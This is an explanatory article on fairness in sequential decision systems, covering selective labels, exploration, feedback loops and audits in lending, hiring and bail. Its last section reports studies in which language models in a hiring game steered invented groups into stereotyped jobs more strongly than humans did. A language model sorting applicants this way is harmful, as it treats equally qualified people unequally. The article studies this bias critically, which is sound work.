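# How sequential decision systems create unfairness that one-time audits miss

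## One-time audits and sequential decision agents

Banks, employers, police forces and advertising platforms use software to make decisions about people or to help staff make them. A fairness audit checks whether this software treats groups differently, such as women and men or Black and white applicants. The usual audit is a one-time audit, which covers one version of the system and data from one period. But many of these systems are decision agents, which make decisions repeatedly and learn from the results. A decision agent's choices affect the data it later learns from, and sometimes they affect the people too. For example, a borrower who fails to repay a loan ends up with a worse credit record. A decision agent can therefore pass its audit and still harm a group over the following months or years.

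A hypothetical lender approves 30 of 100 applicants from group A and 27 of 100 from group B. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.27/0.30 = 0.9, which passes the common "four-fifths" test, a minimum ratio of 0.8. The lender would have failed only if it had approved fewer than 24 applicants from group B.

The test comes from 1978 US hiring guidelines, and the lender here uses the same calculation. Under the guidelines, as published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb with exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and agencies may look at a longer period if the numbers are too small to be reliable. The lender has only 100 people per group, so the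 standard error of the difference in approval rates is about 6 percentage points, and a true gap of 15 points against group B would be just about compatible with what the auditor found.

The guidelines may not last. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The EEOC has put rescinding the guidelines on its regulatory agenda, according to the National Law Review, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Even without the guidelines, ratios of selection rates will probably remain in use, if only because New York City's bias-audit rule for hiring software also uses them.

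### Three measures and the data they need

Write $G$ for an applicant's group, $D=1$ for an approval, $Y=1$ for an applicant who would repay, and $R$ for the score that the lender's model produces, read as a probability of repayment. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

$$P(D=1 \mid G=A) = P(D=1 \mid G=B)$$

To check it, an auditor needs only the decisions and each applicant's group. The four-fifths test is a loose version of it.

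Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to demographic parity. It permits a lender to pick qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, so long as the percentages match, and this can happen without malice when the lender has little data on one group. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates. Their alternative, equal opportunity, compares only the people who would succeed:

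$$P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

Suppose that 60 of the 100 applicants in each group would repay. The lender knows group A well, and 27 of its 30 loans there go to people who would repay. It chooses less well in group B, where only 18 of its 27 loans do. The approval ratio is still 0.9, but 45% of the applicants who would repay in group A get a loan (27 of 60), compared with 30% in group B (18 of 60).

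The lender could not calculate those two percentages, because the 60 includes people it turned away, whose outcomes it never observed. Hardt and his coauthors assume samples that record group, features and true outcome together. This assumption is reasonable in a paper about classifiers but hard for a bank to satisfy.

Calibration by group concerns the score. Among people with a score of 0.8, 80% should repay, whichever group they belong to:

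$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r, G=g) = r \quad \text{for every score } r \text{ and group } g$$

To check calibration, an auditor needs scores, groups and outcomes, which are available together for approved borrowers but not for people below the cut-off. Calibration is also the least demanding of the three criteria for a developer to meet. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, reports that a standard model trained on US census data to predict income was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups without any fairness adjustment. Requiring calibration may therefore change very little.

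The measures can also conflict. If a score is calibrated, its average within a group equals that group's repayment rate. If the scores have the same distribution in both groups, which is demographic parity for scores, the averages are equal too. Both can hold only when the groups repay at the same rate. The chapter illustrates how much the choice of measure matters with a credit example, based on Federal Reserve statistics from 2003 on about 174,000 people. When cut-offs are chosen for profit alone, the share of good payers who are approved is twice as high among Asian consumers as among Black consumers. When approval rates are equal, the share of people heading for serious delinquency who are approved is more than three times as high in the Black group as in the Asian group, and those loans are likely to hurt the people who receive them.

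### From a fixed classifier to a decision agent

A policy is a rule that maps what the lender knows about an applicant to a decision. The simplest policy is a fixed classifier, which approves everyone whose score exceeds some cut-off. The best cut-off depends on the reward, the number that measures the lender's success. The textbook chapter assumes, for illustration, that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. We can therefore set the reward at +1 for a repaid loan, −6 for a default and 0 for a refusal. Lending to an applicant who repays with probability $p$ then earns $p - 6(1-p) = 7p - 6$ on average, which is profitable when $p$ is above 6/7, or about 86%.

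This setup assumes, as the chapter states explicitly, that applicants are drawn at random from a fixed population and that no prediction or decision changes anyone in it. If that holds and the classifier stays the same, a one-time audit works well because next year's result will match this year's, apart from sampling error.

A bandit drops half of the assumption. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler facing several machines does not know which pays best and learns only about the one he plays. Similarly, a lender does not learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Suppose applicants with short credit histories repay 90% of the time, so that each loan to them is worth 0.3 on average. The lender has made five such loans and seen one default, which happens about a third of the time at that repayment rate. Its estimate is now 80%, below break-even, so it stops lending to them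 and gets no further data to correct the estimate.

Regret is the standard measure of what such mistakes cost. It adds up, over $T$ applicants, the gap between the expected reward of the best decision and that of the decision taken:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\, \max_{d}\, r(x_t, d) - r(x_t, d_t) \,\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is what the lender knows about applicant $t$, $d_t$ is its decision, and $r$ is the expected reward. After the lender wrongly refuses a thousand applicants, its regret is 300, but this loss does not appear in its accounts. The sum also excludes what the refused applicants lost.

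The remedy is exploration, which means lending to some of these applicants to learn about them, even though refusing them looks better now. Exploration has drawbacks beyond the occasional default. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, point out that an exploring lender may give different answers to two people with the same features, which could breach European non-discrimination law, and that exploring may be unjustifiable or illegal in high-stakes fields such as employment or essential financial services. They cite an earlier simulation in which randomized policies overtook the deterministic one only at the fiftieth time step. Even so, they reject the alternative of assuming that everyone the lender refused would have defaulted, because it does the most harm to groups about which lenders hold little data.

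In a bandit the lender's knowledge changes, but next month's applicants come from the same population whatever it does. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) objects to exactly this: if actions cannot influence future applicants, the model contains no long-term feedback. A Markov decision process puts it back. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, list its parts. For the lender, the state $s$ could be the incomes and credit scores in each group, and the action $d$ is to approve or refuse. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action: a repaid loan raises a borrower's score, a default lowers it. The lender looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected total reward,

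$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, d_t) \right]$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.9$ per year, a profit ten years away counts for about 35% of the same profit today. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that learn such a policy from rewards. Taking the long view does not by itself make the lender kind, since the reward is still the lender's profit. Damage to borrowers matters only where it reduces later profit, unless somebody writes it into the reward.

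A month after an audit, a bandit's policy may be different, and in a Markov decision process the applicants may be different too.

### What the approval ratio leaves out

The lender refused 143 people, 70 in group A and 73 in group B. Based on the numbers above, 33 of those refused in group A and 42 in group B would have repaid. But outcomes exist only for the people the agent selected, a problem researchers call selective labels.

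The lender's 57 loans also produce the repayment records it will train on next. In group A, 27 repaid loans and 3 defaults bring in 27 − 18 = +9. In group B, 18 repaid loans and 9 defaults bring in 18 − 54 = −36. A lender that retrains on these records will conclude that lending to group B loses money and tighten its standards for that group, though both groups contained the same number of good borrowers. *Classification* describes the same problem in hiring, where a company hires from two groups at equal rates but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other, and the second group ends up with a bad track record. The chapter compares this to the "glass cliff", the tendency of struggling firms to appoint women and people of color as chief executives, and to replace them with white men when results stay poor.

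The nine people in group B who defaulted are also worse off than before they applied. Their scores fall, and they are either refused credit elsewhere or weaker applicants when they reapply. This delayed impact comes after the approvals, all nine of which the auditor counted in the lender's favor.

Finally, people can stop applying. Suppose people in group B hear about the lender's decisions, and only 70 of them apply the following year. The lender approves 19, or 27%, so the ratio stays at 0.9 even though the number of loans to the group has fallen by almost a third. The EEOC's hiring guidelines allow a finding of adverse impact despite a small gap where an employer's actions have disproportionately discouraged a group from applying. But an auditor needs evidence other than the ratio to detect this, because the ratio covers only the people who applied.

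### Feedback loops and performative prediction

In a feedback loop, decisions change the data or the people that later decisions depend on. The lender's retraining creates such a loop. Poor lending choices in group B produce bad records, which lead to fewer loans and so to less evidence that could correct the mistake. This can happen through the records alone, even if no borrower changes.

Performative prediction is a framework for cases where the population does change. Perdomo and colleagues introduced it in 2020. Deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ shifts the distribution of people and outcomes to a new one, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, and, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines it, the model's performative risk is its expected loss on that shifted distribution:

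$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\, \ell(z; \theta) \,\right]$$

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives an example in which a lending model helps make its own predictions come true. A borrower whom the model rates as risky gets a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the model had predicted less risk, some of these borrowers would have received cheaper loans and repaid them. Borrowers can also respond deliberately, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) mentions customers who adjust their finances to game a credit model until it stops working.

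This matters for audits because fairness measures are statistics of a population. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that performativity can make a deployed predictor violate the fairness criterion it was trained to satisfy. The paper proposes predicting what would happen under a given decision, rather than predicting the outcomes that past decisions produced.

### Harm on audit day and harm that comes later

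Audits miss plenty of unfairness for reasons unrelated to time. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a lender that scores people by zip code. Within each zip code, Black and white applicants default at similar rates, so the score is calibrated for both groups. But Black applicants live in zip codes with relatively high default rates, and reliable borrowers there get the same bad score as their neighbors. An auditor who also looked at income and credit history could find this in a one-time audit.

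The same goes for a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, a case that Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) retell in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. The algorithm predicted future cost instead of medical need. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit with the right target variable would have caught this disparity without a forecast.

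The nine defaults in group B, however, have not happened by audit day, and neither have the retraining and the missing applications that follow, so even more detailed records from that day would not include them. Lengthening the audit period helps only up to a point. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that if the number of decisions $T$ is fixed in advance, an algorithm can behave fairly until decision $T$ and with bias afterward, and still meet the requirement.

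The 42 good borrowers whom the lender refused in group B don't fit neatly into either description. They have already lost out by the day of the audit, but the lender's records don't show it, and neither collecting more of those records nor waiting will reveal it. To detect the loss, someone has to lend to a few of these borrowers or find out how they fared with another lender.

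## Learning only from the people selected

A lender that retrains its model approves some applicants, records who repays, and adds those results to its training data before scoring the next applicants. The lender can't observe whether the people it rejected would have repaid, a problem called selective labels, so each new version of the model learns repayment only from people whom earlier versions approved.

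*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail to illustrate the difficulty. A court finds out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases him. The known outcomes therefore come from defendants the judges chose to release, who are not a random sample, and a model that does well on them may do badly on those they detained. Police patrols create a similar gap, since officers mostly record crime where they patrol.

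### Equal records, unequal treatment

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups. It approves 40 people in group A, of whom 36 repay, and 10 people in group B, of whom 9 repay. The default rate among approved borrowers is 10% in both groups. An equal opportunity check on these records also shows no gap, because the lender approved every known good borrower in both groups.

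If 60 applicants in each group would have repaid, the lender approved 60% of the good borrowers in group A and only 15% of those in group B. But if only 15 people in group B would have repaid, it approved 60% of the good borrowers in both groups, which satisfies equal opportunity. The lender's records are identical in the two cases. The approval rates of 40% and 10% would fail a four-fifths test, but the lender could answer that group B contains fewer good borrowers, and its files could not show whether that is true. An auditor can conclude from those files only that between 9 and 99 people in group B would have repaid, so the lender approved between 9% and 100% of the group's good borrowers.

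*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves the general result. When an auditor looks only at approved people, the equal-opportunity gap is zero under any policy, because

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=1, D=1, G=A) = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, D=1, G=B) = 1$$

The paper also covers two other measures, which compare how often decisions are correct in each group and what share of each group could repay. On either measure, the gap can be zero among approved people while a gap remains in the whole population.

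### Estimating the missing outcomes

Lakkaraju and his coauthors' remedy relies on decision-makers who differ in leniency.

This method, called contraction, requires cases to reach the judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70. The analyst uses the model to rank the lenient judge's 90 by risk and removes the 20 riskiest. The court knows what happened to all of the remaining 70, so the analyst can compare their failure rate with that of the strict judge's 70. This works even if the judges noticed things missing from the files. But it provides no information about the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained, and it doesn't help a lender whose decisions all come from one model, because there is no more lenient decision-maker to compare it with. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make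 the decisions*, credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with more rigorous and efficient methods for evaluation under selective labels, which they demonstrated in a criminal justice setting.

Another approach is to reweight the people whose outcomes are known. If a lender approves one in ten applicants with short credit histories, each approved applicant counts as ten. This requires that approved and refused people with the same recorded features would repay at the same rate, and that everyone has some chance of approval. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact answers under conditions like these. When a judge sees information that isn't in the record, the paper can only narrow the range of possible answers, and only for certain measures of error.

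De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the record contains everything the decision-maker saw. For example, if a lender never approves a certain kind of applicant, the data contain no borrowers of that kind to reweight. They propose filling some of the gaps using cases where experts consistently agree. This seems reasonable for a diagnosis that any doctor would make, but if loan officers all refuse a neighborhood out of habit, the filled-in data will reflect that habit.

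A lender can also train a second model to predict the missing outcomes, but its errors can create a gap between groups or hide one. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between the shares of groups A and B who would repay, and $\tilde{\Delta}$ the difference after the lender fills in its predictions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows that

$$\tilde{\Delta} = \Delta + (r_A\,\epsilon_A - r_B\,\epsilon_B)$$

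where $r$ is a group's refusal rate and $\epsilon$ is the average error among its refused members, predicted minus true. Suppose the lender refuses 40% of group A and 80% of group B, and the predictions for refused people are 10 percentage points too low in both groups. The term in brackets is then −0.04 + 0.08 = 0.04. Two groups that would repay equally often appear four points apart, although the model is equally wrong about both.

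### How five loans can shut out a group

So far the lender's policy has stayed fixed. When the lender learns from its records, a few unlucky results can permanently end its lending to a group.

Take a lender for which a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, so that it needs 80% of borrowers to repay. A group that is new to it would repay 85% of the time and would therefore be profitable. The lender makes five loans to the group and continues only if at least four borrowers repay. The chance of two or more defaults is

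$$1 - 0.85^5 - 5 \times 0.15 \times 0.85^4 \approx 0.16$$

About one time in six, then, bad luck leaves the lender with an estimated repayment rate of 60% or less. It stops lending to the group, so it gets no new data to correct the estimate.

Errors in the group's favor don't last. A group that repays only 75% of the time passes the five-loan trial 63% of the time, but the lender then keeps lending, sees more defaults and eventually stops. The rule is also much more likely to wrongly reject a good group if that group has a short record. With 500 loans instead of five, the lender would wrongly reject a group that repays 85% of the time only about once in a thousand trials.

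More frequent reviews make the lender more likely to eventually shut out the group. If it recalculates the repayment rate after every loan from the fifth onward, and stops lending as soon as the rate falls below 80%, the chance rises to about 61%. Each review is another opportunity for bad luck to end the lending, and no review can restart it.

This lender follows a greedy rule, meaning that it always takes the option that looks best on current data. An alternative is to add a bonus for uncertainty and lend as long as an optimistic estimate stays above 80%. A simple version, crude for very small samples, is

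$$\hat{p} + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the repayment rate so far and $n$ the number of loans. After three repayments in five loans, the estimate is 60% and the bonus 43 points, so lending continues. If the group really repays 85% of the time, the estimate will tend to recover. If it really repays 60% of the time, then after 25 loans with 15 repayments the optimistic estimate is down to 79%, and the lender stops.

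In that second case, the 20 additional loans cost the lender about 20 times the profit on one repaid loan. Wrongly refusing 80 applicants from the good group would cost it the same amount, so for a lender that expects thousands of applicants, the longer trial costs little compared with the loss it could prevent. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) derives the optimal policy for the simple case in which the decision-maker ignores individual features. The policy is a threshold that starts out lenient and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate.

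### A hiring algorithm with a bonus for uncertainty

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) compared the two kinds of rule on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only 10% of interviews led to a hire.

The researchers trained both algorithms on the people interviewed in 2016 and 2017. They then had each algorithm choose among the 39,947 applicants of 2018 and early 2019, with the same number of interviews per month as the recruiters. After every 100 applicants they added new outcomes and retrained. The first algorithm used ordinary supervised learning, ranking applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The second added an exploration bonus:

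$$\text{score} = \hat{E}[Y \mid X] + 1.96\sqrt{(X-\bar{X})'\,V^{-1}(X-\bar{X})}$$

Here $X$ stands for the applicant's features, $\bar{X}$ for the average of those features in the training data, and $V$ for a matrix that measures how much each feature varied in that data. The bonus is larger for people who differ from those the company has already interviewed. The formula included race, ethnicity and gender among the features but did not set a target for any group.

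| | Recruiters | Supervised learning | With exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of interviews | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviews | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Interviewed applicants hired (estimated for the algorithms) | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. A supervised learning model more than halved their share of interviews, even though the researchers kept retraining it. A company that tracked only its hiring rate would have considered the model very successful.

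The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because recruiters never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose. The main estimates come from reweighting, and Li and colleagues checked the assumption behind it using the random assignment of applicants to strict and lenient screeners. If recruiters could spot talent that the data missed, the strict screeners should have picked better applicants than the lenient ones, but they didn't. The researchers also compared supervised learning with a model of the recruiters' preferences, using only interviewed applicants. Where the two disagreed, the company hired 17–20% of the applicants favored by supervised learning, compared with 5–8% of those favored by the recruiter model.

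The diversity results are less certain than the table suggests, because the experiment was retrospective. If the exploring algorithm chose 50 theater majors and recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it received only five outcomes. Its uncertainty about theater majors therefore stayed higher than it would have in live use, and so did the bonus it gave them. As a result, the 24.3% may be too high for a real deployment. In addition, "quality" means being hired by the company's own managers, so the measure includes any bias they have. Job performance ratings existed for only 296 people in the training data.

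The researchers also did not see either algorithm learn much during the 16 months, so they simulated a gradual rise in the hiring rate of Black applicants to 100%. The exploring algorithm learned of the change quickly, and supervised learning did so much more slowly. When they instead simulated falling quality in a minority group, the exploring algorithm selected far fewer people from that group. Exploration gives a group a chance to show how good its members are, but it does not guarantee the group a share of interviews.

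The researchers also tried hiding race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm. The Black and Hispanic share of those selected fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. A quota imposed on supervised learning matched the makeup of the applicant pool, but only about 10% of those selected would have been hired. The researchers blame the low hiring rate on the quota's rigid timing, which forced the algorithm to take about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every 100, however strong or weak that batch was.

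### Discrimination without prejudice

All the firms in a labor market can make the same mistake as the five-loan lender. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models a series of firms that each hire one worker. The firms have no prejudice, share all their hiring records and want only the most skilled candidate. They predict skill from characteristics such as test scores and recommendation letters. They use a separate formula for each group in case the same letter means different things in different groups, although the groups are actually identical.

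If the early minority hires happen to do badly, firms underestimate the whole group. Whether they correct this mistake depends on how many candidates compete for each job. With one candidate from each group, the majority candidate is sometimes weak, so the firm hires the minority candidate and later firms have more data about the group. Regret then grows no faster than roughly $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of firms, so the average loss per hire shrinks toward zero.

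With many majority candidates, the best of them is almost never weak. Komiyama and Noda consider a market of $N$ firms with one minority candidate and more than $\log_2 N$ majority candidates, or about ten for 1,000 firms. They prove that the chance that no firm ever hires from the minority again stays substantial as the market grows, and that regret increases almost in proportion to $N$. In their simulations, permanent exclusion was rare when the groups were equal in size and became more frequent as the majority grew.

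They examine two remedies. The first is a government subsidy to firms equal to the uncertainty bonus, which makes it profitable to hire the candidate with the best optimistic estimate. If the subsidy ends once firms have enough data, its total cost hardly grows with the size of the market. The second is the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. It works when interviews reveal a lot about a candidate, but a permanent rule sometimes displaces a stronger majority finalist. In the simulations, a version that ended after 100 hires produced less regret and fairer hiring.

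The case for temporary measures assumes that the groups are identical. If their skills differ, the most efficient policy may not be fair. But the model also leaves out how workers react. Komiyama and Noda note that people who expect firms to overlook them have less reason to invest in skills, which would make the losses larger.

### Who pays for exploration

In the lending example, exploration meant making 20 additional loans. If the group's true repayment rate is 60%, about eight of those borrowers default and damage their credit, while the lender and later applicants benefit from what the lender learned. An exploratory job interview does the applicant little harm. In bail, exploration means releasing someone the judge would otherwise have detained, and that person may commit a new crime that harms someone else.

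In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) compare a minority's regret when an algorithm serves everyone with its regret when the algorithm serves the minority alone. They show that the majority's presence can hurt the minority, even though it supplies more data. In an example inspired by driving directions, a standard algorithm with an uncertainty bonus gave the minority regret that grew like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ users when the majority was present and stayed constant when it was absent. In a slightly different example, the majority helped by just as much. The researchers prove that no algorithm can always match the better of the minority's two results, with and without the majority.

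Raghavan and colleagues also find conditions under which exploration is unnecessary. If users' features vary enough at random, a greedy algorithm does nearly as well as any other, and the harm from the majority's presence essentially disappears. They assume one formula for everybody, so data about the majority also improve predictions for the minority. In Komiyama and Noda's hiring model, each group has its own formula, and a firm can learn about minority workers only by hiring them. Greedy firms in that model can exclude a minority forever, even when applicants vary. A lender should therefore not rely on varied applicants as a substitute for exploration unless it has good reason to think that the same signs predict repayment in every group.

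Exploration carries legal risks, and many people would also object to deliberate randomness in bail or credit decisions. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that people's view of a random procedure depends partly on how familiar it is, and they quote a warning from Kilbertus and colleagues (2020) that "not all exploring policies may be (equally) acceptable to society".

Kilbertus and colleagues nevertheless argue for exploration, because a lender that never takes a chance on uncertain applicants can settle on a bad policy and never discover its mistake. Such a policy harms the good borrowers it refuses, who are easy to overlook because no record shows that they would have repaid. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the policy Kilbertus and colleagues propose approves everyone the current model expects to be profitable and randomly approves some of the others, who would otherwise have been refused.

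This reply is strong for job interviews and reasonable for credit, if the lender counts the harm to borrowers who default. It is weaker for bail, where exploration puts third parties at risk. But in courts that assign cases to judges at random, some releases already depend on chance, and researchers can learn from those without adding more randomness.

### Learning a policy when outcomes are missing

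Two papers from 2026 propose methods that try to account for the missing outcomes during learning. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* presents SELLF, an algorithm that combines reinforcement learning with a second model that predicts the outcomes of refused people. One penalty applies when the estimated fairness gap exceeds half of what the designer will tolerate, which leaves room for prediction errors. Another applies when the people SELLF refuses differ too much from those it has approved in the past. The second penalty encourages exploration, which helps because predictions about refused people are more reliable when similar people have received loans.

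The researchers tested SELLF in a simulated loan market with ten credit-score levels, where a repaid loan raises a borrower's score by one level and a default lowers it by one. The lender again needed an 80% chance of repayment to break even. Three existing fairness algorithms ended up with equal-opportunity gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, compared with 0.38 for an algorithm that ignored fairness. The fairness algorithms measured the gap only among approved people, where it is always zero, so they had nothing to correct.

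SELLF reduced the gap to between 0.03 and 0.05, about the same as under an algorithm with access to every outcome. But it made less money, turning a starting stake of 1,000 into about 1,246, compared with 1,625 for the algorithm without a fairness requirement. In a simulation of bail decisions, the gap in accuracy between Black and white defendants was 0.05 with SELLF and 0.09 without a fairness requirement. In a simulation of school admissions, the gap in students' chances of passing an exam averaged 0.12 under both SELLF and the algorithm with access to every outcome, missing the target of 0.05.

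These simulations started from real data but used simple, invented rules for how people change. SELLF trained for 500,000 steps, and the researchers acknowledge that learning by deploying policies may not be feasible where decisions have serious consequences. Their theory requires that anyone the algorithm might refuse had some chance of approval under an earlier policy. A version of SELLF that always refused people with a low approval probability still met the target in lending and bail, which is encouraging for lenders that cannot randomize every decision.

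Lee and colleagues start from the idea that uncertainty is greater for some groups than for others. They distinguish six sources of uncertainty, including disagreement about which inequalities a lender should correct and the missing outcomes of refused applicants. Their simulation covers three that matter when the lender decides: whether the model is the right one, how precise each prediction is, and what would have happened to people the lender refused. Two applicants may have the same predicted chance of repayment, but if one belongs to a group with little data, her true chance could be much higher or much lower. A cautious lender that prefers more certain predictions will refuse applicants like her more often.

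The simulation runs for ten quarters and compares five ways of lending. One learns only from approved loans. Three explore among uncertain applicants, choosing them at random, by predicted repayment, or because their confidence intervals overlap the cut-off. The fifth also puts a value on the loans the lender refused. In principle, if $g$ is the gain from a repaid loan and $l$ the loss from a default, the utility of a decision is

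$$u = D\,[Yg-(1-Y)l] + (1-D)\,[(1-Y)g-Yl]$$

so that refusing a good borrower counts as a loss and refusing a bad one as a gain.

When the simulated data contained historical bias or errors in recorded repayment, the fifth method produced much smaller gaps between groups without reducing profit. The three exploring methods performed about the same as one another and did not match it. With no bias in the data, the fifth method earned somewhat less. Exploration on its own achieved little here, at least over ten quarters. But the lender knew every applicant's true outcome in the base quarter, so it had far less to learn than a lender starting with five loans to a group.

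It is also unclear why the fifth method worked. Lee and colleagues give a training objective that swaps repayment and default in its second term. Refusing someone who is likely to repay then counts as a gain, so the model can raise its score by predicting higher repayment among people it refuses. Some of the improvement may come from this bias toward predicting repayment, which would help when the data understate a group's repayment but could lead to bad loans when they don't. The researchers offer the simulation as an illustration and do not claim that the method is ready for use. Because the data are synthetic, they could check every refused applicant's true outcome, which a real lender could not.

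## Language-model agents that develop group biases as they act

A greedy lender that shuts out a good group loses money, so it has some reason to look for its mistake. But if all groups are equally good, an agent that settles on one loses nothing, so its false beliefs about the others can last indefinitely. Psychologists demonstrated this in people, and researchers have since found a similar pattern in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

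### False beliefs from early luck

In two experiments, Bai et al. (2022) had 2,404 people play an online game. Each player ran a small business in a fictional city for 40 rounds. In every round, the player dealt with a member of one of four invented groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki) and earned a point, worth one cent, if that person helped. In the main condition, members of every group helped 90% of the time, but the players didn't know this.

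In the larger experiment, with 2,005 people, players who chose their own helpers went to their favorite group about 20 times and their least favorite about six. They then estimated that the four groups would help 84, 72, 62 and 52 times out of 100. Other players, whom the program sent to each group ten times, estimated 90, 84, 77 and 68. These estimates also differ, but with only ten meetings per group, luck alone would produce a gap of about 18 points between the luckiest and unluckiest groups. Free choice widened the gap between the highest and lowest estimates from 22 points to 32. In the first experiment, with 399 people across eight conditions, the gap was 17 points with assigned helpers and 44 with free choice, so the true effect is probably smaller than that experiment suggested.

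Other players made no choices and only watched someone else's choices and results. Their estimates ranged from 89 down to 54, a slightly wider gap. A skewed sample is therefore enough to produce the false belief, and a new decision-maker who inherits the old one's records may also adopt it.

Bai et al. got the same pattern from a simulated agent that started with no preference among the groups. It used Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method that does explore. The agent keeps a range of plausible success rates for each group, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the group with the highest draw. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures with a group, its average estimate for that group is

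$$\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

Every group therefore starts with an estimated success rate of 1/2. Two successes with the Tufa raise their estimate to 3/4, while the other three groups stay at 1/2, far below their true rate of 0.9. The agent now tends to pick the Tufa, who usually succeed, and it has less and less reason to try the other groups. When the true rates were 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%, both the agent and the human players found the best group and judged the groups more accurately.

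### The hiring game

In a later version of the game, the player is a consultant who fills jobs for the city's mayor. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave this version to language models and compared them with 200 human players. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and four applicants, one from each invented group. The model picks one and learns at once whether the hire succeeded. Its goal is to make as many successful hires as possible, and every hire succeeds with probability 0.9, whatever the group or the job. The researchers ran the game 30 times for each model and type of prompt. The models were not retrained during the game and learned only from the record of earlier rounds in the conversation.

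The jobs fall into four types, according to whether people associate them with warmth and competence. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers on competence, childcare aides on warmth, and janitors on neither. The stratification index measures how strongly a player steers each group into particular types of job:

$$\text{SI} = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\,2 - \mathbb{E}_g\big[H(\mathbf{p}_{g,r})\big]\Big], \qquad H(\mathbf{p}) = -\sum_{j} p_j \log_2 p_j$$

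Here $\mathbf{p}_{g,r}$ gives the shares of group $g$'s hires in run $r$ that went to each job type $j$, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of spread. A group whose hires are spread evenly over the four types has an entropy of 2 and contributes 0 to the index. A group that gets only janitor jobs has an entropy of 0 and contributes 2. A group whose hires are half doctors and half lawyers contributes 1.

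| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human players | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning in writing first | 0.89 |
| Average of the frontier models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

"Frontier" here means the most advanced model the researchers tested from each family. Random assignment scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, and ten random jobs rarely spread evenly.

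A second measure, between-group divergence, compares the job mixes of each pair of groups. It is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no job type in common. The players rank in the same order on this measure, with 0.29 for random assignment, 0.56 for people and an average of 0.69 for the frontier models.

An audit of hiring rates could miss these biases. In a completely stratified run, each group gets ten of the 40 jobs, so selection rates are equal, which satisfies demographic parity, even though every doctor is a Tufa and every janitor is a Weki.

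### Bias from the run or from training

The models might have learned associations with the invented names in training, so Wu and colleagues measured how much each group's job mix changed between runs. If "Tufa" sounded like a doctor's name, for example, Tufas would become doctors in every run. A score of 0 means that a group had the same mix in every run, and higher scores mean more variation. The frontier models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so the groups' roles depended largely on what happened in each run.

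The researchers then replaced the invented groups with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used stereotyped jobs. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still stratified heavily, with indexes from 1.21 to 1.52, but the variation across runs fell to between 0.14 and 0.30. Here the models mostly repeated stereotypes they already had.

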